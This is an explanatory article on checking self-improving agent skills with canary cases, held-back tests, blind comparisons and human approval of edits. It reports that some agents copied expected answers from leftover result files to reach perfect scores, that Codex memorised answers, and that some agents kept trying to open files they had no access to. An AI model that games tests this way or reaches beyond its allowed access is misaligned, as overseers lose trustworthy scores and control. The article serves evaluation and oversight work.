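| After edit 3 | 88 | 118 | 4 | 900 |
| After edit 6 | 93 | 118 | 11 | 1,450 |

The first edit used 13 more words to add four facts, which is reasonable, although a gain that small could also be luck. The later edits added nine facts with almost no change in length, but the number of abbreviations rose from one to eleven. The metric counts a fact only if a manager would understand the wording, but a model applies that rule and may be too lenient. A script can count all of this in seconds, but the plot shows only what somebody thought to count.

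The skill has also more than doubled in length. *SkillZip* (2026) found that skills grew to about five times their original length over five rounds of automatic improvement, as repeated rules and narrow exceptions piled up. *SkillBoost* (2026) treats steady growth as a sign that a skill is memorising individual test cases, and presents a method that can shorten an overgrown skill. Growth is a good reason to read the new rules closely, but it doesn't prove memorisation, since editors tend to add rules whether or not the rules help.

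A perfect score also calls for an investigation. One of the contract test sets in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* had 47 cases, including an incorrectly written one that an agent could pass only by reporting an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. Some runs still scored 47 out of 47 because the agents found old result files in their working folder and copied the expected answers. Without access to files, the same skill scored 68.1%.

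The system's designer now plants impossible cases, called canary cases. For the summary skill, the designer could take one report's list of needed facts, add a fact that the report doesn't contain, and leave that fact out of the total. If the checker finds this fact in a summary, either the agent has seen the list or the checker is too lenient. A canary takes a few minutes to write, but it won't catch an agent that copies only some of the answers.

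### Reading the edits and listing what disappeared

Next, the designer should read every edit that the gate kept and ask what it does for a manager. Raising the score does not count as an answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* suggests asking whether the rule would still be correct for a case the editor has never seen, and whether the reason for it lies in the subject or only in the test set.

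For example, an edit might tell the skill to mention any fine above €50,000. This rule is sound if company policy requires managers to act on fines of that size, but it overfits the test set if the editor chose the figure because three test reports contained fines just above it. The wording is the same in both cases, so the editor has to record the reason for each change in the log.

An edit can also do harm by what it removes, and deletions are easy to overlook in a fluent new version. The designer should list the instructions deleted from the skill and, separately, the facts that appear in the old summaries but not in the new ones. Suppose the old skill included the instruction "If the report is a draft, say so," and the editor deleted it because none of the 20 test reports was a draft. The score couldn't reflect the loss, but a manager might now act on figures that the report's author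 is still correcting.

After reading the six edits, the designer might keep the three that put the most urgent finding first, drop the company's history, and tell the agent to check appendices. The designer might reject the edit that encourages abbreviations, the rule about fines, and the deletion of the line about drafts. The loop never tested this combination, and edits can depend on one another, so the designer has to run the new skill on the 20 test reports again. It may find 87 needed facts instead of 93 and may well still be the better skill.

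Reading the skill has limits because a sensible instruction doesn't always produce sensible behaviour. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that, over about fifty rounds, six edits passed the automatic checks on their text and were approved by a reviewing model, but made the results worse. One cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The position of an instruction can matter as much as its content. In the same system, agents in four test cases kept trying to open files they had no access to. The editor added an instruction against this below an existing command to read a file, which fixed two cases. Nearly the same instruction fixed all four when it was placed above the command with a statement that it took priority. A human reviewer would probably have approved either version.

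If each edit takes ten minutes to read and think about, reviewing a dozen takes two hours. That is practical after one night's run, but not after each of a hundred experiments.

### Running the held-back tests

The designer should then test the version that passes this reading on reports that neither the loop nor the designer has used. Designers often hold back too few. In the largest test set in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the editor could use 81 cases, and 19 were held back. An optimization run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the first group and 10.5 points on the second. The close match is weak evidence, because 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and repeating a test sometimes changed the result by one case. Most of the other sets had between four and eight held-back cases, too few to detect anything but a serious failure.

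Suppose the old version of the summary skill finds 80% of the needed facts and the new one finds 88%. With 20 fresh reports and 100 needed facts, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so luck could explain the gain. With 60 reports and 300 facts, the standard error falls to about 3 points, and the gain is more than twice that. Someone has to read all 60 reports to mark the facts, which takes 15 hours at 15 minutes each. This part of the procedure takes the most time, but the same reading can also be used for the test with managers.

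A large gap between the training score and the held-back score means that the loop fitted its test cases too closely, but the new version may still be better than the old one. In the second study by Askarbekuly and colleagues, where lower scores are better, one Codex program scored 0.008 on its training data and 0.079 on held-back data. The held-back score was about ten times worse, but it was still the best of any run. The hand-built program that the Codex program was meant to replace scored 0.760. The designer should therefore compare the old and new skills on the same fresh reports.

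A combined score can also hide or exaggerate a rare failure. Another Codex program mistook a recording for a recitation. The held-back data had only two recordings that weren't recitations, so this one mistake added 0.5 to the program's error. A legal risk missing from a summary calls for its own investigation, whatever the combined score.

The fresh reports should come from several departments and months. Chandran and colleagues tested their best recommendation model on 11 dates. On its best date, the model included the customer's next purchase among its six suggestions 6.90% of the time, compared with 3.79% for the hand-tuned model, an improvement of 82%. Its average over all 11 dates was 6.18%, an improvement of 63%. The gain is still large, but reporting only the best date would have overstated it.

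The editor must not influence which reports go into which group. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) points out that an agent which both writes the skill and divides up the tests could raise a low score by changing the division. But even a carefully separated test uses the same definition of a needed fact as the loop did, so it can't reveal a mistake in that definition.

### Comparing summaries without labels

To find such a mistake, the designer has to watch managers use the summaries. The managers shouldn't know which version of the skill produced each summary, because someone who has heard that the new version is better may read its summaries more generously. Anthropic's *Blind Comparator Agent* follows the same principle with a model as the reader.

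The managers' test should measure decisions as well as preferences. For each of the 60 fresh reports, one manager reads the old summary and another reads the new one, because a manager who read both would remember the first while reading the second. Each manager gets a random mix of old and new summaries. After 30 seconds, the summary disappears and the manager chooses whether to read the report, pass it on or ignore it. The person who marked the needed facts has already read the whole report and recorded the right choice.

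Suppose the managers choose correctly for 42 of the 60 old summaries (70%) and 51 of the 60 new ones (85%). The standard error of the difference is 7.5 points, so the 15-point gain is twice its standard error and probably real. With only 20 reports, the same percentages would have been weak evidence of a gain. At a minute each, the 120 readings take the managers about two hours.

Managers can also say which kind of summary they prefer and what they found missing. Their comments may reveal causes that don't show up in the numbers. For example, a manager may have passed a report on because of an abbreviation that nobody in the department uses. The comments shouldn't override the decisions, because people can like a fuller summary without making better decisions with it.

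This test is poor at catching rare failures. If one report in twenty contains a legal risk, 60 reports will contain about three, so the designer should add more reports with legal risks and analyse those results separately. Managers who know somebody is watching may also concentrate harder than they would between meetings. And the test isn't blind if the old skill produces paragraphs and the new one produces bullet points, because the managers will soon guess which is which.

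Such a large test makes sense only once, for the final candidate, but someone should look at real outputs much earlier. *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) warns that evaluation tools push developers towards generic metrics and full automation before they have looked at their data. The workflow in skills.sh's *skill-creator* has the user review the outputs alongside the scores in every round, then tries the skill on a larger test set. A designer who had read five summaries at midnight could have stopped the original loop before the sixth edit.

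### When to accept and when to revert

The designer can accept the selected version if it meets every limit on the fresh reports and managers decide better with it. If they decide equally well with both versions, the one that uses less time and fewer tokens is the sensible choice. Anthropic's tool for skill authors records the time and tokens each test uses and the share of tests passed, so this comparison needs no extra measurement.

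Some findings call for going back to an earlier version instead of picking out the good edits. If the agent has seen the expected answers, every later score is suspect, and so is every gate decision based on it. The designer should return to the last version from before the leak, fix the leak and start again from there. If managers do worse with the new summaries and nobody can tell which edit is responsible, the old skill should stay in use. Going back takes a minute because the log keeps every version, so there is little reason to spend a day defending a doubtful edit.

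An accepted skill can be introduced in stages. Krentsel and colleagues recommend releasing a change to a small group first, with the conditions for stopping agreed in advance and a tested way to undo it. For example, two departments could use the new summaries for a fortnight and return to the old ones as soon as one misses a legal risk. Askarbekuly's team did something similar when it put its agent-built program into production and kept the old program as an automatic fallback.

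### Turning a failure into a new clause

Rejecting a harmful edit fixes one version of the skill, but the same loop with the same metric will probably propose that edit again. Krentsel and colleagues therefore ask what allowed the failure. If the output broke a written requirement, the evaluator needs a new check. If the output met every requirement but people still reject it, the requirements have to change. If the tests differed from real use, the tests have to change.

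Langfuse's failures needed different repairs. A scripted user who approves the plan would have let the original skill finish its work in the tests, so the editor would have gained much less from removing the approval step. A check that the agent consults the current documentation would have protected the instruction to do so, ideally with a test in which the documentation has just changed. Langfuse could have protected the deleted features by adding codebases that need them. The summary skill's failures can also be sorted by the repair they need.

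| Failure | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Managers can't follow the abbreviations | The model applying the rule was too lenient | A script allows only abbreviations on a company list |
| Summaries no longer say when a report is a draft | No test report was a draft | Add drafts to the tests and mark their status as a needed fact |
| A summary omits a legal risk | The person marking the facts missed it | Correct the list and have a second person mark legal risks |
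| Summaries of very long reports ignore the final chapters | Every test report was short | Add long reports to the tests |

Only the first of these failures needs a new clause in the metric. In the others, the metric was right but the tests or the marked facts were wrong, so adding clauses would have lengthened the metric without solving the problem.

A repair should also cover more than the case that prompted it. *Self-improving agents still need humans* (2026) describes how the developers of goose, a coding agent, use failures on a public benchmark. The agent compares a failed run with another system's successful run on the same task and explains the difference. A person then reviews several of these explanations and decides on the general lesson. According to the article, without that step an agent might write one skill for each benchmark task.

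In one case, the agent goose had enough information to finish a task but kept exploring until it ran out of turns. The developers responded by letting it see how many turns it had used, rather than writing a rule for that task. Seeing the count should also help it in ordinary conversations. Similarly, if the summary skill misses costs that appear only in tables, the fix is to tell it to read tables, not to look at page 14 of one test report.

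After changing the metric, the designer has to score the current skill again, because scores under the old and new rules aren't comparable. The failed case should stay in the test set permanently. OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* recommends a small set of checks whose scores developers can compare over time, so that they notice when something stops working. The designer also has to inspect the next run, since closing one shortcut can encourage another, as happened when the length penalty left a model overconfident.

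Clauses also need maintenance. Krentsel and colleagues recall that the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades became inconsistent and expensive to maintain as they accumulated rules. They suggest recording for each lesson the evidence behind it, where it applies, who is responsible for it and what should trigger a review. For example, a clause that requires summaries to mention a temporary hiring freeze should be removed when the freeze ends.

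### Who should approve the changes

Warp, the software company whose agents learn from comments on their work, has a person approve every change. In Anthropic's account, a Warp agent that sorts incoming problem reports left a label off one report, and a maintainer explained what the label meant and why it applied. A second agent, which runs on a schedule, collected this and other comments and proposed the smallest edit to the skill that would address them. A person then reviewed and merged the edit.

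Approving each change works well here because the edits are small and infrequent, and each comes with the comments that prompted it. Approval also protects against bad feedback, which Warp advises developers to expect. Approving each change also makes sense wherever the metric is incomplete. Lotte thinks most people won't write a complete enough metric and admits that Langfuse didn't.

The main argument against having a person approve every experiment is that it takes too much time and attention. An overnight loop can run a hundred experiments, and someone who has to approve each one will either slow the loop down or stop reading carefully. Most reviews would also find no problems. In the 100-case run in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, none of the safeguards had to intervene. Krentsel and colleagues argue that people should keep authority over important decisions without reviewing every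 step, and they cite research showing that people come to rely too heavily on automated systems.

Extra reviewing models are only a partial substitute, because they can't tell when the requirements they all work from leave something out.

Unattended loops work best on narrow tasks that a program can check. Askarbekuly's agents had at most an hour per run, and their best program had about a tenth of the error of the one it replaced, which the team had built and revised over months. Lotte quotes Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, who ran autoresearch on Liquid, the company's system for filling in web page templates. The loop made Liquid 53% faster and cut the number of objects it created in memory by 61%. A computer can measure both quantities exactly, and tests can check that the pages still come out the same. Even so, Lütke called the result "probably somewhat overfit".

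In these cases, the search for a better version ran unattended, but people still made the important choices, including whether to use the result. Askarbekuly's team chose the final program using held-back results, after redesigning a test setup that had led Codex to memorise answers.

The summary skill can follow the same division of labour. The loop tries edits overnight, unattended, and in the morning the designer reads the dozen or so that the gate kept. A change to the word-counting script could go into use automatically if it passes its tests, because those tests cover everything the script has to do. A change to how the skill reports legal risks should wait for approval from someone accountable for missed risks.
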